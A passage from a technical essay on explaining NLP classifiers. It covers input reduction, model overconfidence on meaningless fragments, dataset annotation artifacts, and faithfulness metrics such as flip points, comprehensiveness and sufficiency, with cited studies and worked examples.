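Ordinary calibration doesn't solve the problem either. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) fed meaningless text to RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. One method removed the half of the tokens with the lowest gradient scores. "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise" became "a–n won do to franchise", and the model still labeled it negative with 99.96% confidence. Across five datasets, the model kept its original label for 69% to 83% of the texts shortened this way, although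 crowd workers judged 86% of the shortened texts meaningless.

Three standard calibration methods cut RoBERTa's calibration error on MNLI, a broader successor to SNLI, from 0.11 to between 0.05 and 0.09, but the share of labels that survived the attacks based on token scores stayed at about 60%. This is expected for temperature scaling, one of the three methods, because it divides the model's raw scores by a single constant, which leaves the top label unchanged on every input. For a two-label classifier, it also preserves the order of confidence among the shortened texts, so exact input reduction must return the same remainder. Entropy training on the meaningless inputs did lower agreement with the original labels, to 35% on average, though accuracy on normal text dropped by more than a point in some cases. Training on examples of bad input reduces the pathology, but a model can be well calibrated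 on real text without such training.

### Rankings that shift during the reduction

Overconfidence explains why a model keeps its answer, but not why leave-one-out highlights sensible words in a full question while a reduction based on the same scores removes them.

The clearest case is the question about the company that won free advertisement in a QuickBooks contest. After the algorithm deletes "contest", "QuickBooks" has the lowest score, so the algorithm deletes it next. This moves "advertisement" from the top of the ranking to the bottom, while the model's answer stays the same.

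The arithmetic behind such a jump is simple. Write x₋ᵢⱼ for the text without tokens i and j. When token j goes, the leave-one-out score of token i falls by

g(xᵢ | x) − g(xᵢ | x₋ⱼ) = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ) − f(x₋ⱼ) + f(x₋ᵢⱼ),

with f standing for the confidence in the original answer. Suppose the confidence is 0.90 for the whole text, 0.90 without "QuickBooks", 0.60 without "advertisement" and 0.91 without both (these numbers are invented). "QuickBooks" scores 0, so it goes first. "Advertisement" scores 0.30 before that deletion and −0.01 after it. The confidence along the path runs 0.90, 0.90, 0.91, and nothing in it gives the shift away.

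Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity. First-order sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and second-order sensitivity is how much those first-order effects change. Zeroing the embedding eⱼ changes the gradient-based score of token i by roughly −eᵢᵀHᵢⱼeⱼ, where Hᵢⱼ holds the second derivatives of f with respect to the two embeddings. That product can be large even if token j's own score is zero. If the output were a sum of one fixed contribution per word, the second derivatives would be zero and the ranking would never change.

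So the remaining words come from a series of rankings, each computed for a different text, and need not match the heat map of the full question. It is less clear how to judge the heat map. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption in this field, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful, so the QuickBooks case would count against leave-one-out. Yet each score accurately measured the effect of one deletion from the current text. It seems at least as reasonable to drop the assumption and conclude that the model came to depend on different words while its answer stayed the same.

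Word importance rankings can shift as words are removed without the remaining text becoming nonsense. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) prunes the written reasoning of large language models, deleting tokens at each step to preserve the likelihood of the answer. The rankings keep changing as the text gets shorter, but the symbols of the calculation tend to survive and the connecting language goes early, so a reader can make sense of the pattern. The shifts alone therefore can't explain a remainder like "did".

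### Cues in the data that people overlook

One possible reason is how the training data was written. To build SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption (the premise) and asked for one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Workers fell into habits that hinted at the label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the workers' sentences alone, without the captions. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it reached about 53%, compared with 35%.

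They call the patterns behind this "annotation artifacts". Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no" or "never". "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and "cat" is also common there because so many photos show dogs. Entailed sentences use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", both of which appear in the example in the workers' instructions. Length is also related to the label. Half of the sentences with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

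A model that has learned these patterns can answer correctly from "nobody" alone, and though its answer looks odd to a person, it is likely to be right on this dataset. Feng and colleagues knew of the artifacts but did not consider them the main cause, because artifacts make it possible to train a model without premises, whereas input reduction shortens the hypothesis only at test time. That distinction is weak, because a model that learned a cue in training will also respond to it at test time.

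Their own transfer experiment favors the artifact reading. The 150 SNLI fragments came in equal numbers from the three classes, so a second model would have matched only 50 of them if it had given every fragment the same default label, but it matched 122. The fragments must have carried information about the class that both models had learned to use from SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues also tested this second model, which scored 92.4% on the test items that their caption-blind classifier got right and 69.4% on the others.

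Still, the known artifacts can't explain every remainder. Input reduction cut the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing", and the model still predicted "contradiction", although the premise also describes people dancing. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed sentences consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of sentences in the other two classes. Both the overlap with the premise and the short length of "dancing" should point to entailment, so a model that relied on those cues would have changed its label. Gururangan and colleagues also note that even the words most strongly associated with a label are infrequent.

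Models newer than those of 2018 still learn these cues. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model that reads only SNLI hypotheses learns "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as signs of contradiction, with an average confidence of 0.84, against 0.62 for its neutral cues and 0.58 for entailment. Replacing crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on machine-written hypotheses alone do much better on another language model's hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that language models share writing patterns of their own.

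### Training a new model on the fragments

A classifier may answer confidently on a strange fragment because it is overconfident or because the fragment contains real information about the label. Training a new network on such fragments can distinguish these explanations. The new network should do well on fragments of unseen examples if the training fragments contain a real regularity, but it should learn nothing that helps if they only trigger a quirk in the original network.

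In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) ran this experiment on photographs. They used the backward selection that finds sufficient subsets of a text on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They kept only the last 5% of pixels remaining in each image, set the others to zero, and trained new networks on the resulting images. The results for one architecture, ResNet18, follow.

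| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| full | full | 95.17% |
| full | selected 5% of pixels | 94.76% |
| full | random 5% of pixels | 10.08% |
| selected 5% | selected 5% | 94.96% |
| random 5% | random 5% | 51.27% |

Four people who tried to classify the selected pixels got 19.2% right, while people get about 94% right on full images. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions without any meaningful feature. Unlike overfitting, it doesn't show up as poor test accuracy, because the patterns the classifier uses also hold in the test set. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists had put rulers beside lesions they already suspected, so rulers predicted cancer in that dataset.

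The fourth row of the table has a weakness, because the first network chose which pixels to keep, based on the full image and its own predicted class. That network was right about 95% of the time, so the positions of the surviving pixels might reveal its prediction, and a new network could learn to classify images from those positions alone. A control that kept the positions and overwrote the colors would show how much this matters. The last row avoids this problem because no network chose its pixels. Its accuracy was 51%, where guessing gives 10%, so 5% of an image holds a good deal of information that people can't use.

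Confidence alone also doesn't explain why sufficient subsets were smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones at every threshold tested. The networks were less confident on the misclassified images, which should have made it harder to reach a threshold with few pixels, so something about the evidence itself must differ.

Unlike reduced SNLI inputs, the pixels that suffice for one image classifier transfer poorly to another. When Carter and colleagues gave the pixels selected for one ResNet18 to a second ResNet18 with different starting weights, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. The second network could have learned from such pixels if trained on them, but it had learned to rely on other patterns. An image with thousands of pixels can be classified correctly in many more ways than a short hypothesis can.

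Carter and colleagues point out that Feng and colleagues never checked whether their fragments reflected a statistical property of the dataset. The closest experiment to such a check for text is by Gupta and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa only on sentences with shuffled words and tested it on normal ones. On MNLI it reached about 97% of the accuracy of a model trained on normal sentences. This shows how little the task depends on word order, but it can't show that a fragment of one or two words is informative, because shuffling keeps every word.

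### Pretrained transformers

In the most direct follow-up to the 2018 work on text, *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (2020), Longpre, Lu and DuBois applied input reduction to BERT and XLNet, two pretrained transformers, on six question-answering datasets. The remainders still averaged only between 1.05 and 2.65 tokens. This suggests that weak models were not to blame, since better ones should then have needed more words. On SQuAD, BERT was more confident on the remainder than on the full question in 85% of cases.

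The remainders were far from random. Two copies of a model that differed only in their training seed produced remainders with 57.1% overlap, against 13.8% for random fragments. Remainders made with a model from one dataset also worked for models trained on another, closing 46.6% of the performance gap between random fragments and full questions. Longpre and colleagues then used a simplified version of the entropy fine-tuning. People could answer more of the new remainders (43.5% exactly right, up from 32.0%), but the models' scores fell by 0.2 points on their own datasets and by 2.7 ± 1.1 points on others, so the fine-tuning seems to have suppressed something useful.

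They conclude that neither poor calibration nor dataset-specific bias explains the remaining words well, and that the fragments may contain features that generalize even though people can't interpret them. The evidence supports a narrower claim on both points. Pretrained models are better calibrated on real text, but a model that grows more confident when its question loses most of its words is overconfident on fragments, as Feng and colleagues had proposed. Transfer between datasets rules out cues peculiar to one dataset, but not cues that all six share. For example, "who" and "when" were among the most common remaining tokens, and in any such dataset they narrow the answer to a person or a date.

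*Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) builds on the link between the remaining words and cues in the data. It applies input reduction to whole datasets with RoBERTa models, using integrated gradients to choose which tokens to mask, and collects the remaining words as candidate shortcuts.

### What the procedure adds

Some of the strangeness comes from the test itself. Longpre and colleagues found that the most common remainder on SQuAD was the empty string, at 40%. For those questions the paragraph alone was enough, so any last word would have passed the test. Empty remainders also lower the average length. If the 40% share holds for BERT, whose SQuAD remainders averaged 2.32 tokens, then its non-empty remainders averaged almost four.

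A classifier outputs a label for every input, even an empty one. When this default label matches the original prediction, input reduction can keep removing words without changing the label. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, found an extreme case. Before any training on the task, BERT and RoBERTa gave nearly every text the same label, which was "positive" for film reviews. With such a model, input reduction would remove almost every word of a positive review, and the remaining word would not explain the prediction.

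The search itself can also produce meaningless remainders. If a three-label classifier reacted to single words at random, each word would have a one in three chance of producing the original label. In a ten-word text, the chance that at least one word would do so is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%. A thorough search would therefore nearly always find a one-word remainder, and it would be meaningless. Real fragments can't all be such flukes, since they transfer between models, but an individual remainder could be one until someone tries it on a second model.

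Even a striking pattern across many examples can come from how the removal algorithm is coded. In one of Carter and colleagues' networks, the remaining pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image because of how the algorithm broke ties.

### Language models of 2025 and 2026

Large language models usually do these tasks without training on them, so they could have escaped the habits of SNLI and MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all nouns from MNLI items and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each of eight language models retained,

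R = 100 · (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (full accuracy − chance).

The seven models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% on MNLI. They kept 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to write sentences that fooled strong models. This test removes words by class instead of by ranking, but it raises the same puzzle of why models can correctly label texts that people often can't.

The models might have memorized MNLI. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had other language models write new items about events after September 1, 2026, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. With nouns removed, all eight models did better on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way did better on the cue-free items. Memorization can't produce this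 pattern on new items, but reliance on cues predicts it. The models didn't need the cues when they had the full text, since they scored 93% to 98% on intact cue-free items. So if a model keeps its label after words are removed, this shows that it can classify from the cue, but not whether it does so when it has the whole text.

Default answers were still a problem. When nouns were removed, one model gave the same answer to at least 96% of the items in each of three datasets. Another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, seemed to retain only 22% of its MNLI performance, but correcting for its preferred answer raised the figure to 49%.

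On tasks with fewer such cues, cutting words lowers accuracy. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) filtered questions by part of speech for eight language models on arithmetic, science and common-sense benchmarks. Removing only function words lowered accuracy, and stricter filters made it collapse. A few words could still be enough to keep a model's answer, because a fixed filter doesn't search for those words. Similarly, the image networks were 10% accurate on random pixels and 95% accurate on selected ones.

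Language models can also handle odd fragments when a search selects them. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that pruning the worked examples in a prompt can raise a model's performance, even when the result no longer reads as natural language. Performance was measured against correct answers over many inputs, so overconfidence alone couldn't improve it. The remaining text stays readable when larger units are removed. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) deletes whole steps of a model's written reasoning. On average, 46% of the steps could be removed, with the original answer preserved in 86% of cases, and a reader could still follow each remaining step.

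### Unreadable words and wrong explanations

An explanation can be correct even when people can't use the remaining words it selected. Calling it wrong for that reason assumes that the model uses the same evidence as people do, which much of the research above contradicts. Feng and colleagues also reject this inference in the Broncos case. Leave-one-out gave "Broncos" a low score in the full question, and they attribute the failure to the model, which did ignore the word.

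Chen and colleagues ran something close to a controlled test. They kept the explanation method fixed (a sampling estimate of Shapley values) and varied the amount of training data. Fine-tuning BERT on nine film reviews raised its accuracy from 50% to 60%, and the top words for the negative label were common ones unrelated to sentiment. With ten times as much data, accuracy reached 85% and words such as "bad" and "good" appeared. Since only the amount of data changed, the odd words in the first explanation most likely reflected a poor model. Rejecting that explanation as implausible would have meant ignoring a useful warning about the model.

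Jacovi and Goldberg make it a rule that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of an explanation's quality. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude correct labels from these tests, since a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. They illustrate the danger with a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived at it. Carter and colleagues argue that if a model relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful method should output them, and a method that favors sensible-looking regions will hide the model's fault.

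The human studies are still worth running because they measure how much a model's evidence overlaps with ours, and a small overlap is a reason to distrust the model on new data. They can't settle whether "did" explains the model's answer to the Tesla question. The model keeps that answer when "did" is the only word left, whether or not people find that sensible. But a one-word question is an out-of-distribution input, and the model may handle the full question quite differently. Testing this requires deleting words from the full question, starting with the highest-ranked ones.

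## Removing the top-ranked tokens until the prediction flips

To check whether a classifier needs its top-ranked words, an experimenter can delete them from the full text, highest-ranked first, until the predicted label changes. The flip point is the number of tokens removed by then, or their share of the text. A good ranking should produce an early flip, but an early flip can also have other causes, such as the original label having scored only slightly higher than the next one.

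### The procedure and its two scores

For a text x with L tokens, the test has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on x and record the predicted label c(x), whether or not it is correct.
2. Rank the tokens by attribution score, from r₁ (highest) to r_L (lowest).
3. Remove r₁ and run the classifier on the rest. While the label stays the same, go on to remove r₂, r₃ and so on.
4. At the first change of label, record how many tokens are gone and what the new label is.

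Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, introduced the simpler of the two usual scores, the top-token flip:

T(x) = 1 if c(x without r₁) ≠ c(x), and 0 otherwise.

The other score, the flip fraction, is older. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, used it under the name "switching point", a year before Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, whom later papers often credit with it. It is the share of tokens removed at the first change of label:

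F(x) = k / L, where k is the smallest number for which c(x without r₁, …, r_k) ≠ c(x).

If the label never changes, researchers usually set F(x) to 1. They average both scores over a test set and take a high T or a low F as a sign of a faithful ranking. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still presents both as standard measures.

Neither score requires probabilities or correct answers, so the test works on a classifier that outputs only labels. T takes one extra run of the classifier, while F takes one for each token removed. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) counted an average of 9 runs per text for single sentences from film reviews and 79 for whole reviews.

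The experimenter can rank the tokens once or rank them again after every removal. In "a great and superb film", the either-word classifier needs only one of the adjectives to keep its label, so leave-one-out initially scores all five words at zero. If the experimenter breaks ties from the left and never updates the ranking, the label flips at the fourth deletion, "superb". With updating, "superb" moves to the top once "great" is gone, and the label flips at the third deletion. A fixed ranking tests the heat map that a user would see, while an updated ranking tests how well the attribution method finds a necessary set. The studies below use fixed rankings.

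### Flip points for one film review

The table shows the flip points for three removal orders under the either-word and both-words classifiers.

| Order of removal | Either-word classifier | Both-words classifier |
|---|---|---|
| great, superb, film, and, a | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| great, film, superb, and, a | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| film, and, a, great, superb | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| average over all 120 orders | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

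On the either-word classifier, every ranking fails the top-token test because no single deletion changes the label. The flip fraction separates good rankings from bad ones, but only within one classifier's column. Deleting words in random order flips the both-words classifier's label after two deletions on average, and even the best ranking for the either-word classifier needs two.

### What experiments have found

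Nguyen trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on two tasks: telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and telling posts in a Christianity newsgroup from posts in an atheism newsgroup. These are the average shares of words that she had to delete to change the neural network's prediction:

| Ranking | Film reviews | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4% | 88.8% |
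| LIME, 500 samples | 19.7% | 53.3% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 6.6% | 25.9% |
| Leave-one-out | 6.4% | 26.6% |
| Gradient | 6.4% | 22.3% |

The test detects that LIME improves as it draws more samples, which is a point in the test's favor. The logistic regression provides a further check because its weights give each word's true contribution, and leave-one-out ranks the words in the correct order. With this ranking, the label flipped after 4.5% of the words were removed from film reviews and 16.0% from newsgroup posts. The difference must come from the tasks, since the ranking was correct in both. Nguyen suggests that a few strong words can determine the sentiment of a review, while evidence about a topic is spread over more of the text.

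She also showed crowd workers the texts with the top 10 or 20 words highlighted and asked them to guess the neural network's output. On film reviews, explanations with earlier flips led to somewhat better guesses, even after she controlled for the network's confidence. On newsgroup posts that the network had correctly assigned to the positive class, earlier flips went with worse guesses. In one post from the atheism group, the highlighted words included "thank", "mail" and "seminary". Deleting only a few words flipped the label, but the workers wrongly guessed that the network had answered "atheism". The flip point correctly measured how much the network depended on those words, but the workers could not have known that such words were more common in the Christianity group.

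Serrano and Smith tested attention weights in networks that sort questions by topic or predict the star rating of a review. They set weights in the last attention layer to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. Their results therefore concern the information reaching that layer, not the original words directly. In their main networks, this layer assigns weights to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per document. Even so, in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removing the largest weight nor removing a randomly chosen one changed the predicted label.

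Next they removed weights from the top down. Several hundred weights have too many subsets to test, so they looked for rankings that flipped the label after fewer removals than ranking by attention weight did. Any such ranking proves that the top attention weights were not the smallest set that could flip the label. Ranking by gradient often flipped it sooner. In every network with an encoder, the component that mixes information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in at least 1.6 times as many documents as it needed more. This comparison can't prove that any ranking puts the smallest set on top, because an even smaller set may exist that none of the rankings found.

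Zhou and Shah applied both scores to RoBERTa on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences averaging 19 words.

| Ranking | Top-token flips (higher is better) | Share removed at the flip (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% |
| Gradient | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| Random | 3.4% | 72.3% |

No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-token test, because leave-one-out gives the top rank to the word whose deletion lowers confidence most. With two labels, if any single deletion flips the prediction, deleting that word does. The 26.4% is therefore also the share of sentences in which deleting one word can flip the classifier's prediction. In the remaining sentences, nearly three quarters of the total, no word is necessary on its own.

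On the flip fraction, leave-one-out drops to fourth of the five methods, which shows that a method good at finding one decisive item can be poor at finding a decisive group. The drop is probably due to redundancy, since a word with a close substitute elsewhere in the sentence gets a low score and so ranks low. Serrano and Smith found a similar reversal. Their gradient ranking usually needed fewer removals than attention to flip the label, but in 14 of 24 networks its first removal flipped the label less often.

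Chan and colleagues compared real rankings with random ones and counted how often the real one scored better on each measure. For BERT, it did better in 8% of pairs on the top-token flip, 68% on the flip fraction and 77% on comprehensiveness. The 8% is low mostly because of ties, since both rankings score 0 whenever neither top word flips the label. The top-token flip is so coarse that a single text rarely shows which of two rankings is better.

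They also give the example "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", for which LIME has the best flip fraction of four methods and the worst sufficiency score, while leave-one-out has the reverse. They treat this as a contradiction between the measures, but both results can hold, because the flip fraction tests whether the top words are necessary and the other score tests whether they are sufficient.

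### Passengers among the removed words

A flip proves that the removed tokens are jointly necessary under the chosen replacement operator, but not that each removal contributed. When removing "great", "film" and "superb" in that order flips the either-word classifier, the label would have changed even if "film" had stayed. The removed tokens are the shortest run from the top of the ranking that changes the label. *Towards Transparent AI* calls them a "minimal set", but as "film" shows, some of them may be unnecessary for the flip.

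The flip also doesn't show that the last token removed matters more than the others. Deleting "superb" flips the prediction only because "great" is already gone, and if the order were reversed, deleting "great" would flip it.

Much of the ranking also has no effect on the score. Swapping two tokens above the flip leaves the score unchanged, and so does any reordering below the flip. For the either-word classifier, 12 of the 120 possible orders tie for the best score. Some of them rank "a" above "film" and others rank it below, and the test can't show which is right.

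As the either-word classifier showed, redundant evidence delays the flip even when the ranking is perfect. Serrano and Smith give this as part of the reason some labels did not change when the largest weight was removed, since several sentences in a question about sports may each identify the topic. They also point out that if hundreds of items have to be removed before the label changes, a list of those items is too long to help a reader, even if it is the shortest list possible.

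### Predictions that never flip

Removing tokens from the top of the ranking eventually leaves an empty text, which the classifier also labels. If that label differs from the original one, every ranking produces a flip by the time the last token is removed. Otherwise, the prediction may never flip.

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, discuss a system that keeps advertisements off objectionable web pages. The system treats a page as harmless unless it finds evidence to the contrary, so deleting words from a harmless page normally does not change its label. Martens and Provost therefore explain only the objectionable label. Deletion cannot identify words missing from a page, and they say a page is often not labeled objectionable because it contains none of the countless word combinations that would have triggered the label.

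Some texts with the default label do flip. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" for both an empty text and "a superb cast in a dull film". Deleting "superb" leaves "dull" as the only opinion word, and the label may well turn negative. So an experimenter can't rule out one class beforehand and has to run the test to find out which texts never flip.

How researchers handle texts whose prediction never flips can change the average fraction of tokens removed a great deal. Suppose that 60 of 100 texts flip after 10% of their tokens are removed and the other 40 never flip. Scoring the 40 as 1, as Zhou and Shah do, gives an average of 0.46. Leaving them out, as Serrano and Smith do, gives 0.10. Readers can't tell from the first average that most texts flipped early, or from the second that 40 never flipped.

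Published averages can be hard to interpret for this reason. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that, with their best attention-based ranking, flipping the prediction required removing an average of 33% of the tokens in film-review sentences, but 77% in tweets of about the same length that mention drugs and may report side effects. The ranking may be worse on tweets, but the higher average could also come from a large group of tweets that never flip, because "no side effect" is a natural default label.

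The default label matters for large language models too. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to classify 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews. They deleted words in steps of 5% and averaged the share of changed labels over 20 steps. A random ranking scored 0.177, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.169, and the best method reached 0.262. After the last step, every review is the same empty text and should get the same label, so only about half the labels can differ from the originals. This limits how high any ranking can score, but it doesn't explain why integrated gradients scored below a random ranking.

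### Labels that flip back

Further deletions can restore the original label. A good classifier labels "The film was not bad" positive. Deleting "not" leaves "The film was bad", which changes the label to negative. Deleting "bad" as well leaves "The film was", which a classifier that defaults to positive labels positive again. So "not" is a necessary set by itself, but adding "bad" makes a set that is no longer necessary.

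The flip fraction records only the first change, here at 1 of 5 tokens. Removing two tokens at a time would miss it. Steps of 5% could also miss a flip, since each one removes ten words from a 200-word review. A binary search, which saves time by trying half the ranking first and then narrowing down, fails too because it only works if a changed label stays changed. Recording the label after each token is deleted, until the text is empty, avoids the problem and shows whether the flip lasted.

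### Small margins and narrow classifiers

A small change can flip a prediction that is close to the decision threshold. Suppose a classifier adds a fixed contribution from each word to a starting value and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. Five words contribute 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. With a starting value of −0.5, the total is 5.5. A stricter classifier with a starting value of −5.5 has a total of only 0.5.

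| Order of removal | Total of 5.5 | Total of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (3, 2, 1, 0, 0) | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Reversed (0, 0, 1, 2, 3) | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The worst possible ranking flips the label of the text with the narrow margin as soon as the best possible ranking flips the label of the text with the wide margin. In Nguyen's data on film reviews, the rank correlation between the neural network's confidence and the flip point was 0.81 for leave-one-out and for gradients, and 0.93 for LIME with 500 samples. A difference in flip point between two reviews therefore mostly reflects how confident the network was. Comparing two rankings on the same reviews, as Nguyen also did, removes the difference in margin.

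Comparing flip points across classifiers is even riskier. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) describe two linear models with four features, all present in the input. The features contribute 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in one model and 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the other, so both models output 1.0, and the correct ranking is known in each case. They use the example to criticize scores that average the output over all removals, but it shows the same problem with flip points if the decision threshold is 0.5. Removing the top feature lowers the second model's output to 0.3, which flips the prediction. The first model's output falls to 0.6 after one removal and 0.3 after two, so its prediction flips only at the second. The two explanations are equally faithful, and the flip points differ because the second model depends on fewer features.

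This casts doubt on one of the main results of Chrysostomou and Aletras. They added a component to their networks that gives each word in the vocabulary its own weight, regardless of context. On medical records averaging 2,180 words, the label then flipped after removing an average of 44 tokens instead of 220, and they concluded that the attention-based explanations had become more faithful. But the new component changes the classifier as well as the ranking. In most cases, the retrained networks also flipped sooner under leave-one-out and integrated gradients, which had not changed. At least part of the gain probably comes from the retrained networks depending on fewer words.

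Serrano and Smith found that the number of removals needed to flip a prediction depended on the network's encoder. Networks with recurrent encoders, which spread information across the whole text, needed the most. Those with convolutional encoders, which mix only neighboring words, needed fewer, and those with no encoder needed the fewest. Even random removal orders mostly flipped predictions sooner in the networks with no encoder than in the others, which Serrano and Smith take as a sign that those networks' decisions are brittle.

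### Reporting flips and shrinking the set

An average flip fraction mixes many things, so it is better to report the share of texts that never flipped and, separately, the median flip point of those that did. Splitting both figures by predicted label shows whether the default class is responsible for the late or missing flips. One extra run on an empty text identifies that class. When several rankings are compared, their medians should cover the same texts. Otherwise a poor ranking could look better by failing to flip the hardest texts.

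For a single text, the set of removed words is more useful than the flip point, provided the set contains only words needed for the flip. Martens and Provost define an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes the class, while removing any smaller part of the set does not. In their tests on documents, such sets often had about a dozen words. The experimenter can reduce a flipping set to one of this kind by putting the removed tokens back one at a time, leaving each in the text if the label stays flipped and taking it out again if the old label returns.

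For the order "great, film, superb" on the either-word classifier, this goes as follows:

| Token put back | Text | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | a and superb | positive | remove it again |
| film | a and film | negative | leave it in |
| great | a great and film | positive | remove it again |

The result is "great" and "superb", the smallest necessary set. The check takes at most one run per removed token. Starting with the lowest-ranked token makes sense because the highest-ranked words then stay in the set when there is a choice.

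If labels can flip back, one pass may leave a set that is still too large, because restoring any one token may bring back the old label even when restoring two together would not. Input reduction stopped at "not bad great" for the same reason. For a small set, trying every subset shows whether a smaller one would work. Ten tokens have 1,024 subsets, which is few enough to try for one important decision but too many to try for every example in a test set.

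A minimal set can omit words the classifier needs. Suppose the classifier needs both "great" and "superb", and the ranking puts "great" first. Removing "great" flips the prediction, so the test stops and returns only that word, even though deleting "superb" alone would also have flipped it. To find such words, the experimenter has to put "great" back and test the others.

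## Drawing the curve and computing the area

A flip point doesn't show how far the confidence had fallen before the label changed, and a text whose label never changes has no flip point. Plotting the confidence after every removal keeps this information, and the area between the curve and the starting confidence summarizes it in one number. Most published scores for attribution methods are areas of this kind. Researchers use the same few names for different formulas, so two papers can report different scores for the same ranking.

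### Two curves from one ranking

Take a text x with N tokens, ranked from r₁ to r_N, and let f be the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the full text. That label stays fixed throughout, even if another one overtakes it. The experimenter draws two curves:

- The removal curve starts with f for the full text. The experimenter removes r₁, then r₂ as well, and so on until the text is empty, and plots f after each step.
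- The insertion curve starts with f for the empty text. The experimenter puts back r₁, then r₂, and so on until the text is complete, again plotting f after each step.

Read from right to left, the insertion curve shows what happens when the experimenter removes the lowest-ranked tokens first, so it isn't the removal curve in reverse. After two insertions the text contains only r₁ and r₂, while after two removals it contains everything except those two tokens.

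The table shows both curves for "a great and superb film", with its words ranked "great, superb, film, and, a". The probability of "positive" is again either 0.9 or 0.2.

| Tokens removed or inserted | Removal, either-word | Removal, both-words | Insertion, either-word | Insertion, both-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
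| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A good ranking makes the removal curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early. No ranking of this review's words could make any of the four curves jump sooner.

### From the curve to a score

Samek and colleagues introduced the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, for images. They averaged the drop in output over all steps, including step zero, and then over all images:

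AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ [f(x) − f(x after k removals)] ⟩, for k = 0 to L,

where L is the number of steps and the angle brackets stand for the average over the dataset. They stopped after 100 steps, which replaced 15.7% of each image, because they cared mainly about the regions at the top of the ranking.

Work on text usually removes all the tokens and computes two scores. In the version that Edin and colleagues use, these are

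comprehensiveness = 1/N · Σ [f(x) − f(x without r₁, …, r_k)], for k = 1 to N,

sufficiency score = 1/N · Σ [f(x) − f(r₁, …, r_k alone)], for k = 0 to N − 1.

Comprehensiveness is the average drop along the removal curve (higher is better), and the sufficiency score is the average gap between the insertion curve and the original confidence (lower is better). For the either-word classifier, the drops after each removal are 0, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, so comprehensiveness is 0.56. The only gap on the insertion curve is 0.7 for the empty text, so the sufficiency score is 0.14. The both-words classifier has a comprehensiveness of 0.70 and a sufficiency score of 0.28.

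Two rankings can have equal areas but different flip points. Suppose two rankings of a four-token text produce these confidences:

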